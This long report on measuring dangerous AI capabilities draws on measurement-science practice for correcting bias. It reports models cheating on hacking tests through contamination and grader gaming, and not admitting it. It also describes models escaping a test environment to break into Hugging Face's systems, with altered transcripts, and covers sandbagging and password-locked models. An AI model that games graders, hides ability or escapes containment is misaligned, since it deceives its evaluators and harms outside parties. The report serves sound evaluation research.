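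CAISI, a US government centre that tests AI models, divides cheating on tests into two kinds. In solution contamination, a model obtains the answer, for instance by finding a walkthrough of a hacking puzzle online. In grader gaming, it exploits a weakness in the automatic scoring, for instance by writing code that works only for the test's checks.

Every model AISI checked for cheating on its hacking tests sometimes tried to cheat, according to AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*. The Decoder reports rates for the five models, from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% (67 of 475) for GPT-5.4. The true rates may be higher, because AISI used an AI monitor that can miss cases. The rates count attempts, whether or not they succeeded, so they don't show how much cheating would have raised the scores. AISI also reads transcripts by hand before it publishes a capability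 result, and it knows of no successful cheating in its published results.

Cheating can make a test almost impossible to interpret. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold. The measured time horizon depended heavily on how METR treated the runs in which it detected cheating.

| Treatment of runs with cheating | Time horizon at 50% success | 95% interval |
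|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | – |

METR did not consider any of these figures robust. It still judged the model to be below OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement, but based this on other test scores and the long-term trend in AI progress.

Counting cheating as success makes the score too high, but counting it as failure, which is METR's usual method, can make the score too low, because a model that took a shortcut might have been able to solve the task properly. To find out, testers would have to remove the shortcut and rerun the task.

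OpenAI (2026) described an extreme case in July. It was testing the hacking ability of GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased model, both with reduced refusals. The models escaped their isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI first said that the models obtained the test's solutions there. According to Angulo and colleagues, independent investigators instead found that the attack targeted the scoring system.

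Either way, a high score from those runs would not be a valid measure of performance on the intended tasks. But breaking into a real company was itself strong evidence of hacking ability, so an evaluator who simply marked the runs as failures would have understated the models' capability.

### Graders that are too lenient or too strict

An automatic grader may accept work that a person would reject. METR (2026) asked four maintainers, who decide which changes a software project accepts, to review 296 repairs that five AI models wrote for SWE-bench Verified, a widely used programming test. The maintainers accepted only 68% of the original human-written repairs, although the projects had used all of them, so METR adjusted the models' results for this strictness. Even after the adjustment, the models' average success rate was 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than with the automatic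 grader.

The maintainers rejected some changes because the code did not work or broke other code, and in those cases the grader was too lenient. They rejected others because the code was untidy, which would not bother an attacker. METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the remaining problems with code quality, so part of the 24-point difference may be due to under-elicitation.

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in another programming test, SWE-Bench Pro, are broken. Some have checks that let incomplete work pass. For 9.4% of all tasks, this was the problem that human reviewers named most often. Other tasks require details that the instructions never mention, so correct work fails. The best models passed 80.3% of all tasks. If 30% are broken, those models must have passed at least a third of the broken ones, and such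 passes are poor evidence of ability.

### Credit for failures that are easy to fix

METR's rule that easily fixed failures, such as refusals, may count as successes is meant to correct for under-elicitation, but it can overcorrect.

In the example with 40 successes in 200 runs, suppose that 20 of the failures were refusals. Counting all 20 as successes would raise the score from 20% to the 30% threshold. But if the model would succeed at only a quarter of those tasks once it stopped refusing, the correct score would be 22.5%. Fixing the cause of the refusals and repeating those runs is more accurate, because the model still has to complete the tasks.

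METR makes it harder to throw out a suspicious success than to excuse a failure. Otherwise, a developer who wanted a low score could dismiss real successes as flukes. Evaluators may change and rerun a task only if the code has a clear bug, or if people now find the task much easier than they did originally. Evaluators also need specific evidence that the model has memorised a task, not just an unusually high score, before they exclude it for that reason. These rules will sometimes leave a score too high, but they make it harder to manipulate a test so that a model scores below the threshold.

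### Picking the best of several scaffolds

Evaluators who work hard on elicitation can introduce another upward error. Suppose they try ten equally good scaffolds, each with a long-run success rate of 20%. They run each one 50 times and report the best score. The standard error of each score is

√(0.20 × 0.80/50) ≈ 0.0566.

The best of ten averages about 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the expected score is

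0.20 + 1.54 × 0.0566 ≈ 0.287,

or 28.7%. This calculation uses a bell curve, and the exact figure is 29.0%. About 47% of the time, the best score is 30% or more, which would be a false alarm.

The factor of 1.54 also appeared in the earlier example of a criminal group choosing among ten setups. Those setups really differed, so the group could use the best one again and get the same benefit. Here the extra 8.7 points are luck. If the evaluators run all the scaffolds on the same 50 tasks, the scores will tend to rise and fall together, which will make the effect smaller.

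As with tuning prompts, evaluators can remove this error by choosing a scaffold on one set of tasks and reporting its score on another. Luck on the first set doesn't affect the second, so the expected score is 20%. A scaffold that really is better would keep its advantage on the second set. METR's guidelines recommend splitting the tasks this way and treat a much higher score on the first set as a warning sign.

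The error grows with the number of scaffolds an evaluator tries. With 50 runs per scaffold, the best scaffold's score is expected to be about 3 points too high if two are tried, 9 points if ten are tried and 14 points if a hundred are tried. Testing only one scaffold avoids the error but makes it more likely that the evaluator misses a better one. Extra runs reduce this error but not under-elicitation. With 1,000 runs per scaffold, the best of ten would score only about 2 points too high. Evaluators who keep some tasks for the final score have no reason to try fewer scaffolds.

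### Accurate scores on easy tasks

An accurate score can still make a model look more dangerous than it is. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones, the simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, in three of ten attempts. But AISI warns that its simulated networks are easier targets than many real ones, because they have no active defenders or defensive software and a model is not penalized for setting off alerts. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself once it had access, but could not tell whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

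The three successes were genuine, so the score has no upward error, but it is uncertain how well the score predicts real attacks. Barnett and Thiergart explain that a 60% score on a set of cybersecurity questions is a good guide to other questions from the same set, but real situations do not come from that set.

This difference affects what an evaluator should correct. Evaluators can remove leaked questions, or close a shortcut and rerun the task. They should usually account for easy tasks when they set the threshold. If a developer chose a threshold of 30% because the test was easier than a real attack, discounting the score later for the same reason would correct for it twice.

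AISI also found that Mythos Preview was still making progress when it reached the 100-million-token limit, and expected it to do better with a larger budget. The same result may therefore understate what the model can do on an undefended network and overstate what it could do on a defended one.

### Do the errors offset each other?

Upward errors could cancel the elicitation gap in an overall score. If leaked answers add 10 points and weak elicitation removes 10, the total is correct, but the scores on the tasks that matter may still be wrong.

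Suppose a hacking test has 100 short tasks and 100 long ones. Some of the short tasks have leaked, and the token budget is too small for many of the long ones.

| Tasks | Successes the reference actor could get | Effect of leaked answers | Effect of the small budget | Measured successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 short | 50 | +15 | 0 | 65 |
| 100 long | 30 | 0 | −15 | 15 |
| All 200 | 80 | +15 | −15 | 80 |

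The overall score of 40% is exactly right because the errors cancel. But if the threshold is set at 30% success on the long tasks, because they resemble whole attacks, the test wrongly places the model below it. The model's true success rate on those tasks has reached 30%, but its measured rate is only 15%.

Real tests could easily have this pattern. A small token budget cuts off the longest tasks first. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that contamination affects easy and hard questions differently, leaving most of a test's useful information in the hard ones.

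Errors that understate and overstate capability sometimes affect the same task. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that engineers checked 138 tasks that the company's o3 model did not consistently solve and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, often because the test rejected correct solutions. Yet GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. In at least one of them, the test required a detail that the instructions did not mention, and the model recalled it from the software's release notes.

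In a case like that, contamination can cancel the effect of an unfair test. But OpenAI did not assume that the two errors canceled out across the benchmark. It stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, then withdrew that recommendation after finding the broken tasks described above.

Evaluators also find upward errors more easily than missing elicitation. CAISI used an AI tool to search its old test transcripts and found cases of both kinds of cheating, which people then checked. Transcripts can also reveal some elicitation problems, such as a broken tool or a refusal, but they can't show how a model would have performed with an untried scaffold. As evaluators get better at removing cheating, they also remove any offset it provided to the elicitation gap.

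Evaluators will miss some cheating. In AISI's experiments, models did not reliably admit to cheating when asked, and often did not mention it in their written reasoning. Angulo and colleagues report that the transcripts in the Hugging Face case had been altered. Undetected cheating may therefore offset part of the gap, but evaluators would not know how much.

That uncertainty matters even if the best estimates of the two errors sum to zero. In the example with a score of 20%, suppose the evaluators estimate that upward errors added 10 points and weak elicitation removed 10. They are unsure of both figures, with a standard deviation of 5 points for each. The best estimate is still 20%, but if the errors are independent, its standard deviation is

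√(2.8² + 5² + 5²) ≈ 7.6 points.

The one-sided 95% upper limit rises from 24.7% to about 32.5%, which is above the threshold, so a model that seemed to pass comfortably no longer passes.

The interval would widen less if the two errors tended to grow together. This might happen if more capable models both cheated more and had more ability that weak elicitation missed. But AISI found no clear relationship between a model's capability and how often it tried to cheat.

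Readers of published results can rarely estimate either error. Angulo and colleagues arranged an audit of 41 documents from AI organisations and academic researchers. Only 13% reported the elicitation budget, and none addressed all five routes for contamination. The two people who classified the documents often disagreed, so the 13% figure is approximate.

### The case that tests overstate danger

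The best argument that current tests overstate danger is that they often leave out the hardest parts of causing harm. CSIS calls a capability dangerous only if it significantly weakens an obstacle on a believable path to harm. In biology, many obstacles are physical. CSIS cites a study in which non-experts with AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible plan for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. But in Active Site's trial, AI had no significant effect on whether novices completed the core laboratory tasks.

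AI has also helped scientists design working viruses that infect bacteria. In an experiment that CSIS describes, researchers made and tested nearly 300 AI-generated designs, and 16 worked. The researchers needed expert knowledge, specially trained models, DNA synthesis and extensive laboratory work. A novice with the same models would lack most of the rest.

People who make this argument can add that the elicitation gap may have shrunk. The choice of scaffold now makes little difference on many programming tests, and developers often test models with their safeguards removed, which gives testers an advantage over ordinary users. If testers have elicited a recent model well, a high score on a biology test could easily overstate what a novice would achieve with it.

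The argument is weaker for cybersecurity, where a model can carry out much of an attack by itself. OpenAI concluded from the Hugging Face incident that the abilities models had shown in AISI's simulations also apply in real-world settings. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion, which supports AISI's caution about networks without defenders, but the models had already reached its production systems.

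Even in biology, the difficulty of laboratory work is mainly a reason to set thresholds higher or use more realistic tests. It doesn't change whether a better-elicited model would reach a threshold of, say, 30% success on written tasks.

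## How does measurement science treat a bias that is not corrected?

Evaluators may know roughly how much better a model would perform for a skilled attacker than it did in their tests. They could then correct the score, widen its error bars, or leave both unchanged and mention the problem in their report. Engineers, chemists and medical laboratories face the same choice when an instrument reads too high or too low, and they still disagree about which option is best.

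The *Guide to the Expression of Uncertainty in Measurement* (JCGM, 2008), usually called the GUM, sets out the international rules. JCGM is a committee of measurement and standards organisations.

### Correcting the result

Under the GUM, a laboratory should look for every source of bias, estimate the size of each one it finds, and correct the result for any that are large enough to matter. It then includes the uncertainty of the correction in the uncertainty of the result. For example, if a scale reads 5 grams too low and the laboratory knows this to within half a gram, the correction is 5 grams and its uncertainty is half a gram.

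In the earlier example, 40 successes in 200 runs gave a score of 20% with a standard error of 2.8 percentage points. Suppose the evaluators estimate the elicitation gap at 6 points, with a standard uncertainty (an uncertainty expressed as a standard deviation) of 2 points. The corrected score is 26%. If the errors in the score and the correction are independent, the standard uncertainty of the corrected score is

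√(2.83² + 2²) ≈ 3.46 points.

Multiplying this by 1.645, the same factor as before, gives an expanded uncertainty of 5.7 points. The upper limit is now 31.7% instead of 24.7%, so the model no longer passes.

The evaluators can't get the figure of 2 points by rerunning the test. But the GUM also accepts standard uncertainties based on other knowledge, including expert judgement, and combines them by the same formula. So in principle it would accept an estimate of the gap based on similar models or tests.

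Some laboratories leave the result uncorrected and add the known bias to its uncertainty. JCGM advises against this except in very special circumstances. In the example, this method would give a score of 20% plus or minus 11.7 points, or roughly 8% to 32%. A reader would think 8% was as plausible as 32%, although the evaluators' best estimate is 26%. The GUM also warns against confusing an uncertainty with a safety limit. A developer can add a safety margin, but readers should be able to tell it apart from the measurement.

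An appendix to the GUM discusses an exception. A temperature sensor may need a different correction at each temperature, and working them all out may cost too much if the laboratory wants to quote a single uncertainty for the sensor's whole range. Laboratories sometimes add the largest correction to the largest uncertainty. The GUM suggests instead applying the average correction to every reading and including the variation around that average in the uncertainty.

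Evaluators could do the same for a set of tasks. If the gap ranged evenly from 2 points on the shortest tasks to 10 on the longest, the average correction would be 6 points, and the variation would add a standard uncertainty of 2.3 points. But the average correction would be too small for a threshold that concerned only the long tasks.

### Errors that go only one way

The GUM also covers errors that always have the same sign. In a titration, a chemist adds a reagent until a signal shows the reaction is complete, so the amount added is always slightly more than necessary. JCGM advises choosing a probability distribution for the excess, then using its average as the correction and its standard deviation as the uncertainty. If the excess is equally likely to be anywhere between zero and *C*, the average is *C*/2 and the standard deviation is *C*/√12.

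If evaluators knew only that the elicitation gap was between 0 and 12 points, they would again add 6 points to the score, but with a standard uncertainty of 3.5 instead of 2. The upper limit would be about 33%. If the gap could be as large as 20 points, the upper limit would be about 40%. The result depends heavily on the largest gap the evaluators consider possible.

According to JCGM, the uncertainty of the measurement method may be the hardest kind to evaluate. Other methods, some of them unknown or impractical, would probably give systematically different results, and often a laboratory can only estimate the difference from general knowledge. AI evaluators face the same problem with scaffolds that nobody has tried. Measuring the same thing by several methods, or in several laboratories, can reveal part of the difference. But a bias that nobody has recognised still makes the result wrong,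 and it cannot be included in the uncertainty calculation.

### Three ways to include an uncorrected bias

Correcting every result is not always practical. *Guidelines for Expressing the Uncertainty of Measurement Results Containing Uncorrected Bias* (Phillips, Eberhardt and Parry, 1997) describes a manufacturer whose position indicators all read about 0.5% too high. Customers need accuracy only to within 1%, so adjusting each indicator may not be worth the expense. NIST's *Treatment of uncorrected bias* adds that a correction is hard to defend when a laboratory has documented a bias but does not fully understand its cause and cannot reproduce it.

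Phillips and colleagues compare three ways to include such a bias in the uncertainty. In their formulas, *u* is the standard uncertainty the result would have if the bias were corrected, and *k* sets the level of confidence. The bias, *b*, is the measured value minus the true value, so it is negative for under-elicitation. The table applies each method to the AI test, with *u* = 3.46 points, *k* = 1.645 and *b* = −6 points.

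| Method | Distance from score to upper limit | Upper limit | Below 30%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combine the bias with the standard uncertainty | *k*√(*u*² + *b*²) = 11.4 points | 31.4% | No |
| Combine the bias with the expanded uncertainty | √((*ku*)² + *b*²) = 8.3 points | 28.3% | Yes |
| Add the signed bias to the expanded uncertainty | *ku* − *b* = 11.7 points | 31.7% | No |

The choice of formula decides the verdict here, although the score, the gap and the uncertainties are the same in every row.

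The two formulas with square roots treat the bias as if it were another random error, which the other errors could partly cancel.

Phillips and colleagues calculated how often each kind of interval would contain the true value if the random errors followed a bell curve. They used a factor of 2, which should give about 95% confidence, and a bias twice the standard uncertainty. Combining the bias with the expanded uncertainty gave less than 80% confidence. Combining it with the standard uncertainty gave nearly 100%, so the interval was much wider than necessary. Adding the signed bias kept the confidence at 95%.

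In the AI example, only the upper limit of 28.3% lets the model pass, and its real confidence is about 74% instead of 95%. The limit of 31.4% has a confidence of about 94%, which is close enough for most purposes. But if *u* stays the same and the gap exceeds about 6.7 points, combining the bias with the standard uncertainty gives a higher upper limit than adding the signed bias, and so causes more false alarms.

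An uncertainty interval that is too wide can be very expensive in a factory. Phillips and colleagues consider a part whose size must fall within a certain range, where the interval would take up 25% of that range if the laboratory corrected for bias. With an uncorrected bias of four times the standard uncertainty, the interval takes up 37.5% of the range if the laboratory adds the signed bias, and 56% if it combines the bias with the expanded uncertainty. If the laboratory combines the bias with the standard uncertainty, the interval takes up over 100% of the range, so no part could pass inspection.

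Phillips and colleagues recommend including the signed bias in the uncertainty interval, which makes the interval asymmetric. It extends *ku* + *b* below the measured value and *ku* − *b* above it. If either distance is negative, they set it to zero to avoid confusing users. In the AI example, *ku* + *b* is −0.3 points, so the lower distance becomes zero and the interval runs from 20% to 31.7%. Correcting the score would have given 20.3% to 31.7%.

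The upper limit is the same as it would be with a correction. A developer that leaves its score uncorrected but properly accounts for the gap is therefore no more likely to get a below-threshold verdict than one that corrects it.

### Adding several biases

A measurement may have several biases, some positive and some negative. Phillips and colleagues add the biases with their signs. They combine the uncertainties by taking the square root of the sum of their squares. In one of their examples, a measuring machine reads 4.0 micrometres too low, and warm air in the factory makes parts read 6.5 micrometres too high. The net bias is +2.5 micrometres, and the standard uncertainties of 5.3 and 8.0 micrometres combine to 9.6 micrometres.

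The laboratory then fits an accessory that makes the machine read 2.0 micrometres lower. It estimates that its figure of 4.0 micrometres already includes 30–50% of this new bias, so it leaves out 40% of the 2.0 micrometres to avoid counting that part twice. It adds the remaining 1.2 micrometres, which makes the net bias +1.3 micrometres, and includes the uncertainty of the overlap in the total.

Similar overlaps can occur in AI tests. Suppose that poor scaffolding lowers a score by 5 points, a small token budget lowers it by 4, and leaked answers raise it by 1. Better scaffolding would waste fewer tokens, so the evaluators think that between 1 and 3 of the 4 points lost to the small budget are already part of the scaffolding's 5. Their best estimate of the overlap is 2 points, and the net bias is

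−5 − 4 + 2 + 1 = −6 points.

If every overlap between 1 and 3 points is equally likely, its standard uncertainty is 1/√3, or about 0.6 points.

But improvements in elicitation can also reinforce each other. In Glazunov and Brand's memory corruption tests with the easy shortcut removed, better tools and extra attempts each raised GPT-4 Turbo's score by 0.06 on their own. Together they raised it by 0.29, more than twice the sum of the separate gains. Subtracting an overlap from that sum would have made the estimate even worse, so it is safer to measure the combined effect directly.

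### Recovery in chemical analysis

Chemical analysis has a bias much like under-elicitation. To measure a pesticide in food, a chemist first has to extract it into a simpler solution, and some of it usually stays behind. The instrument can measure only what the chemist extracted, so the result is too low. *Harmonised guidelines for the use of recovery information in analytical measurement* (Thompson, Ellison and colleagues, 1999) defines recovery as the proportion of the substance that the laboratory extracts and presents for measurement.

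A common way to estimate recovery is to add a known amount of the substance, called a spike. Suppose a sample of flour reads 8 micrograms of a mould toxin per kilogram. The laboratory adds 10 micrograms per kilogram to another portion of the same flour, which then reads 15.5. It has recovered 7.5 of the 10 micrograms, or 75%. If the original toxin behaves in the same way, the corrected result is

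8 / 0.75 ≈ 10.7 micrograms per kilogram.

If the legal limit is 10, the correction moves the flour from below the limit to above it.

The estimate of recovery is itself uncertain. For a measured value *x* and a recovery *R*, with standard uncertainties *u*ₓ and *u*ᵣ, the relative uncertainty of the corrected result is

√((*u*ₓ/*x*)² + (*u*ᵣ/*R*)²).

If the reading has a relative uncertainty of 4% and the recovery is 75% with a standard uncertainty of 5 percentage points, the corrected result has a relative uncertainty of 7.8%, or 0.8 micrograms per kilogram. Thompson and colleagues say it is a mistake to conclude from the larger figure that the correction makes the measurement less precise, because the raw reading's 4% leaves out the bias.

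Laboratories can also estimate recovery by analysing a reference material, which is a sample with a known concentration. But few suitable reference materials exist. Producers of food reference materials have to dry and powder them to keep them stable, and the substance being measured may be easier or harder to extract from a powder than from fresh food. Recovery can also depend on concentration. If the inside of a flask absorbs a small, fixed amount of a pesticide, the laboratory may lose almost all of it at very low concentrations and hardly any at high ones. Thompson and colleagues therefore recommend checking recovery across at least ten varied samples and then monitoring it whenever the laboratory uses the method.

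A spike can lead a laboratory to overestimate its recovery, because a toxin that formed inside a grain may be bound to it more tightly than a toxin that a chemist has just added. The spike is then easier to extract, and the corrected result is still too low. If part of the original substance cannot be extracted at all, Thompson and colleagues say that laboratories should not try to correct for it, and should describe the result as a measurement of the "available" substance only.

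Barwick and Ellison (1999), in *Measurement uncertainty*, favour estimating recovery for a whole analytical method at once, which takes less experimental work and avoids the difficulty of adding up errors that overlap or reinforce each other.

### When rules require a correction

Thompson and colleagues recommend correcting for recovery unless there is a specific reason not to, such as when recovery is already close to 100% or when the authorities set the legal limit using uncorrected results. The second reason could also apply to an AI developer that chose its 30% threshold by looking at scores from equally weak setups, because correcting new scores would then count the gap twice.

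A laboratory also does not correct for recovery if the method defines the quantity being measured. Thompson and colleagues call such methods empirical. For example, a regulation might limit the amount of lead that a specified acid extracts from a toy in two hours. Recovery is then 100% by definition, because lead that stays in the toy does not count. A developer could similarly define its threshold as 30% success with a particular scaffold and token budget. This would remove the elicitation gap from the calculation, but the developer would still need a reason to believe that a model below the threshold would be safe even if attackers had better setups.

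Under European Union rules on mould toxins in food, laboratories must correct for recovery where appropriate, but need not do so when recovery is between 90% and 110%. Under the same rules, an inspector rejects a shipment only if the corrected result minus its expanded uncertainty, calculated with a factor of 2, is above the legal limit. In the flour example, 10.7 minus 1.7 is 9.0, so the shipment would be accepted even after the correction.

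The EU rule favors the seller when a result is uncertain, whereas the AI test in the earlier example passes a model only if the upper limit on its score is below the threshold. Under a rule like the EU's, the same model would pass even with its corrected score of 26%, because 26% minus the uncertainty is far below 30%. Correcting for the gap therefore doesn't settle who should bear the remaining uncertainty.

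### Disagreements over practice

Many chemists do not accept correction as a general policy. AOAC International, an association that sets standards for analytical methods, endorsed the scientific principles in Thompson and colleagues' guidelines but not the advice to correct results as a rule. International food standards published by FAO, the UN's food and agriculture agency, also adopt the guidelines without that advice, but keep the requirement that laboratories state whether they have corrected a result and by how much.

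Opponents of correction have some good arguments. A recovery measured in one food may not apply to another, and a small apparent loss may be due to random error, in which case correcting for it makes the result worse. Some also worry that the larger uncertainty of a corrected result would look bad in court. This argument is weak, since an uncorrected result looks more precise only because its uncertainty leaves out the bias.

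Eurachem's *Treatment of an observed bias*, a 2017 leaflet for analytical laboratories, is more cautious than the GUM. It recommends removing a significant bias by improving the method, which for an AI test means better elicitation. If that isn't possible, a laboratory may correct for the bias if it can estimate the size reliably and the correction suits every kind of sample. Eurachem does not generally recommend correcting for a bias whose cause is unknown.

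The laboratory also has to decide whether to correct the bias by adding a fixed amount or multiplying by a factor. In the AI example, correcting 20% to 26% could mean adding 6 points or multiplying by 1.3. If the same model scored 5% on a harder test, adding 6 points would give 11%, but multiplying by 1.3 would give 6.5%. An evaluator who had measured the gap on only one test would not know which was right.

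Eurachem considers a correction worthwhile only if the correction is less uncertain than the uncorrected result. A 6-point correction with a standard uncertainty of 2 points would probably meet this condition, but one with a standard uncertainty of 10 points would not. Eurachem admits that it is difficult to give clear guidance on a significant bias that a laboratory doesn't correct. The laboratory can do nothing, report the recovery separately, or include the bias in the uncertainty.

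Leaving the elicitation gap uncorrected is a poor choice when testing against a capability threshold, because it assumes the gap is zero, the value that makes a pass most likely. If evaluators have only a rough estimate of the gap, it is better to include it with a large uncertainty than to leave it out.

Medical laboratories have a similar dispute. Westgard (2021), in *Uncertainty in How to Calculate Measurement Uncertainty*, points out that ISO/TS 20914, an international guide for these laboratories, has no formula for a medically important bias that the laboratory can neither remove nor correct. The guide does have formulas for random variation, the uncertainty of a calibration, and the uncertainty of a bias correction. The gap is a practical problem because regulators or accreditation bodies may forbid laboratories from adjusting patients' results.

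*Estimation of the measurement uncertainty and practical suggestion* (Rigo-Bonnin, Diaz-Troyano and colleagues, 2021) calls the treatment of bias "a matter of debate". Some specialists want to leave bias out of the uncertainty because they think the manufacturer's calibration already accounts for it. Rigo-Bonnin and colleagues reply that some manufacturers still prepare calibration materials in-house, without linking them to a recognised reference. Other specialists want laboratories to remove the bias, correct for it or include it in the uncertainty. According to Westgard, Rigo-Bonnin's group combines the bias with the standard uncertainty.

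Westgard prefers to add the signed bias, and uses an example to show why. Suppose the true value is 100, the random error has a standard deviation of 10, and the instrument reads 20 too low, showing 80. Adding the signed bias gives an interval from 80.4 to 119.6, centred on the true value. Combining the bias with the standard uncertainty gives 36.2 to 123.8, and combining it with the expanded uncertainty gives 52 to 108. Westgard argues that a laboratory can correct the interval even when it is not allowed to correct the result.

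Several other formulas are in use. *The top-down approach to measurement uncertainty* describes two European guides that give different formulas for the contribution of bias, using the same kind of data. According to *Evaluation of measurement uncertainty results calculated by two different methods*, ISO/TS 20914 allows a laboratory to leave out the uncertainty of the bias if the test shows no medically significant bias, needs no in-house calibration factor, and gives results that agree with those of a peer group of laboratories. Agreement with the peer group would not reveal a bias that the whole group shared.

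In *The Concept of Uncertainty as Applied to Chemical Measurements*, Horwitz and Albert object more fundamentally to the GUM's approach. They argue that in chemistry, unlike physics, bias is hard to identify and remove, so chemists should monitor it by comparing results from many laboratories. This works well if some laboratories' results are too high and others' are too low, but it would not remove a one-sided error such as under-elicitation.

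### The need for a known reference

All these formulas require a number for the bias, which a laboratory normally gets by measuring something whose value it already knows. Phillips and colleagues' measuring machine read 4.0 micrometres too low on average in 15 measurements of a reference standard of known length. A chemist can compare the amount of toxin measured in the spiked flour with the amount that was added. To estimate an elicitation gap in the same way, evaluators would need a model whose attainable score they already knew.

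## Can the elicitation gap be quantified at all?

No AI model has a certified score in the way that a reference standard has a certified length. Every score depends on the test setup, and there may always be a better setup that nobody has tried or even invented. Testers who get 20% learn that the model can score at least 20%. If another team then gets 35%, the lower bound rises to 35%, but the model's maximum may be higher still. A sceptic would conclude that the elicitation gap can't be quantified, because it is the difference between a measured score and a maximum we will never know.

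*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger et al., 2024) defines a model as having a capability if some reasonable prompt makes it perform well. A prompt is reasonable if it doesn't supply the capability itself. Asking a model to act as a professional translator is reasonable, but pasting in a French–English dictionary is not. One good prompt is enough to prove that the model can translate, but to prove that it can't, testers would have to rule out every reasonable prompt, and there are far too many to try.

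The sceptic is right about a model's absolute limit, but a threshold for misuse usually depends on the narrower question of what certain people could do with the model.

### The gap for a stated actor

An evaluator can measure the gap once they have specified the reference actor's skill, time and money. In the running example, the actor was a criminal group with two engineers and a month. A developer could hire five pairs of engineers with similar experience, give each pair the model and a month, and score their final setups on tasks they had not seen. Suppose the pairs reach 24%, 27%, 29%, 31% and 35%. The developer's own testers reached 20%, so the gap is 9 points for the median pair and 15 for the best.

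Methods that nobody has invented don't affect this estimate, because a group with a month can use only what exists that month. The developer still has to decide whether to count the median pair or the best pair, and with a threshold of 30%, the model passes only if the median is used. The best pair is the more sensible choice if many criminal groups are likely to try, but five pairs may be too few to show how well the best of a hundred groups would do. Hiring more pairs would reduce that uncertainty, so the main obstacle is cost.

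Redwood Research describes a simpler approach, in which a red team of testers plays the part of the attackers. If the red team is at least as good as the attackers, its score is an upper limit on theirs, even if it doesn't resemble them. Redwood's example is a red team of 100 full-time contractors, who would outnumber the likely pool of lone terrorists and probably be more skilled. Redwood thinks this comparison is relatively straightforward, since it mostly involves labour and skills.

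Results from hacking competitions suggest that the elicitation gap is hard to quantify. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (Petrov and Volkov, 2025) describes a contest in March 2025 in which AI agents and human teams had 48 hours to solve 20 puzzles. One entrant had spent about 500 hours developing its agent and another had spent 17. Petrov and Volkov's organisation, Palisade Research, entered Anthropic's Claude Code with a prompt for this kind of puzzle and no other changes. All three agents solved 19 of the 20 puzzles.

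The puzzles may have been too easy to show a difference between the agents. In a larger contest a week later, the 500-hour agent solved 20 of 62 puzzles and Claude Code solved 5. But about two-thirds of those puzzles required the agent to interact with other machines, which Palisade's setup was not designed to do. Hours of work were a poor guide to the result in the first contest, and this missing feature may have mattered more than hours of work in the second.

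Limited human skill can also cause under-elicitation. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) studied 41 players with an AI assistant and found that poor prompts and missing context often limited them more than the model's reasoning did. Autonomous agents, which wrote their own prompts, beat most of the human teams and came second overall. A red team of such players would have got less out of the model than an autonomous agent. A developer who wants an upper limit should therefore test with the best available automated agent as well as skilled people.

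Redwood's argument also assumes that the model and the tools around it stay the same. If the model runs only on the developer's servers, the developer can repeat the test as methods improve and restrict access if the score rises too far. But nobody can recall a model once its weights are public, and its future users may have much better methods. Redwood doubts that any developer's red team could match the entire machine-learning research community. The sceptic has a better case for these models, because the developer has to predict what future methods will elicit as well as measure what current ones do.

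### Premises for prompting and fine-tuning

A capable red team could still miss an ability that the model would show in real use. Redwood sets out what a developer would have to believe to rule this out. If the testers only write prompts and scaffolding for a "helpful-only" model, which is a version trained to assist with any request, they need three premises:

- They have listed the ways in which the model might underperform, such as an aversion to dangerous tasks or a habit of imitating people when a better strategy exists.
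- Helpful-only training removes most of these.
- The ones that remain are unlikely.

If they fine-tune the model on the dangerous task itself, they need two different premises:

- Any underperformance on the final test would also have occurred on the training tasks.
- Training removes it. This requires that underperforming earns a worse training score, and that the model then changes as a result.

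Testers can list only the causes of underperformance they have thought of, so the list is hard to complete. In Glazunov and Brand's experiments, adding one sentence to the prompt more than doubled Gemini 1.5 Flash's score, and few people would have listed the lack of that sentence as a risk.

When there are few tasks, the training tasks may not match the test tasks. Redwood imagines a developer who randomly splits ten dangerous tasks into five for training and five for testing. If the model underperforms on only one of the ten, that task has an even chance of ending up in the test half, and training on the other five may never correct the problem.

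Training scores can mislead too. A model trained to copy human demonstrations learns to do worse when the demonstrations are worse than its own best work. Redwood gives the example of a set of AI research tasks on which AI agents checked their scores about eight times as often as human experts did. A model that copied the experts might lose the benefit of checking so often.

A model that underperforms on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging, can defeat several of the estimates below.

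Hiring five teams for every model would be expensive. Researchers have mostly used four less direct methods, each of which produces a different kind of number.

| Method | What it produces |
|---|---|
| Hide a known ability in a model and try to recover it | An estimate of how much the testers' methods recover, for that artificial model only |
| Have a second team or an open competition try to beat the first score | A lower bound on the gap, or an estimate for one actor if the team resembles that actor |
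| Return to an old model with later methods | A lower bound on the old model's gap, which becomes a forecast when applied to a new model |
| Extend a curve from cheap runs | A forecast of what more tokens or attempts would add |

### Models with a known hidden ability

Greenblatt and colleagues made something close to a reference material. They trained a model to answer well if the prompt contains a password and to imitate a much weaker model if it does not. Testers then try to restore the good performance without the password. Since the score with the password is known, they can calculate how much they have recovered, much as a chemist does with a spiked sample:

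recovery = (score after elicitation − locked score) / (score with password − locked score).

If a model scores 10% without the password and 60% with it, and fine-tuning raises the score without the password to 55%, then fine-tuning has recovered 45 of the 50 percentage points lost to locking, or 90%.

The main experiments used models with about 7 billion parameters, which were small even in 2024. Greenblatt and colleagues locked them on programming, maths, multiple-choice questions and explaining mistakes in code. On tasks that required long answers, one good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance, and 512 demonstrations were not much better than four. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred demonstrations. Demonstrations from one subject often unlocked others, even when each subject had its own password.

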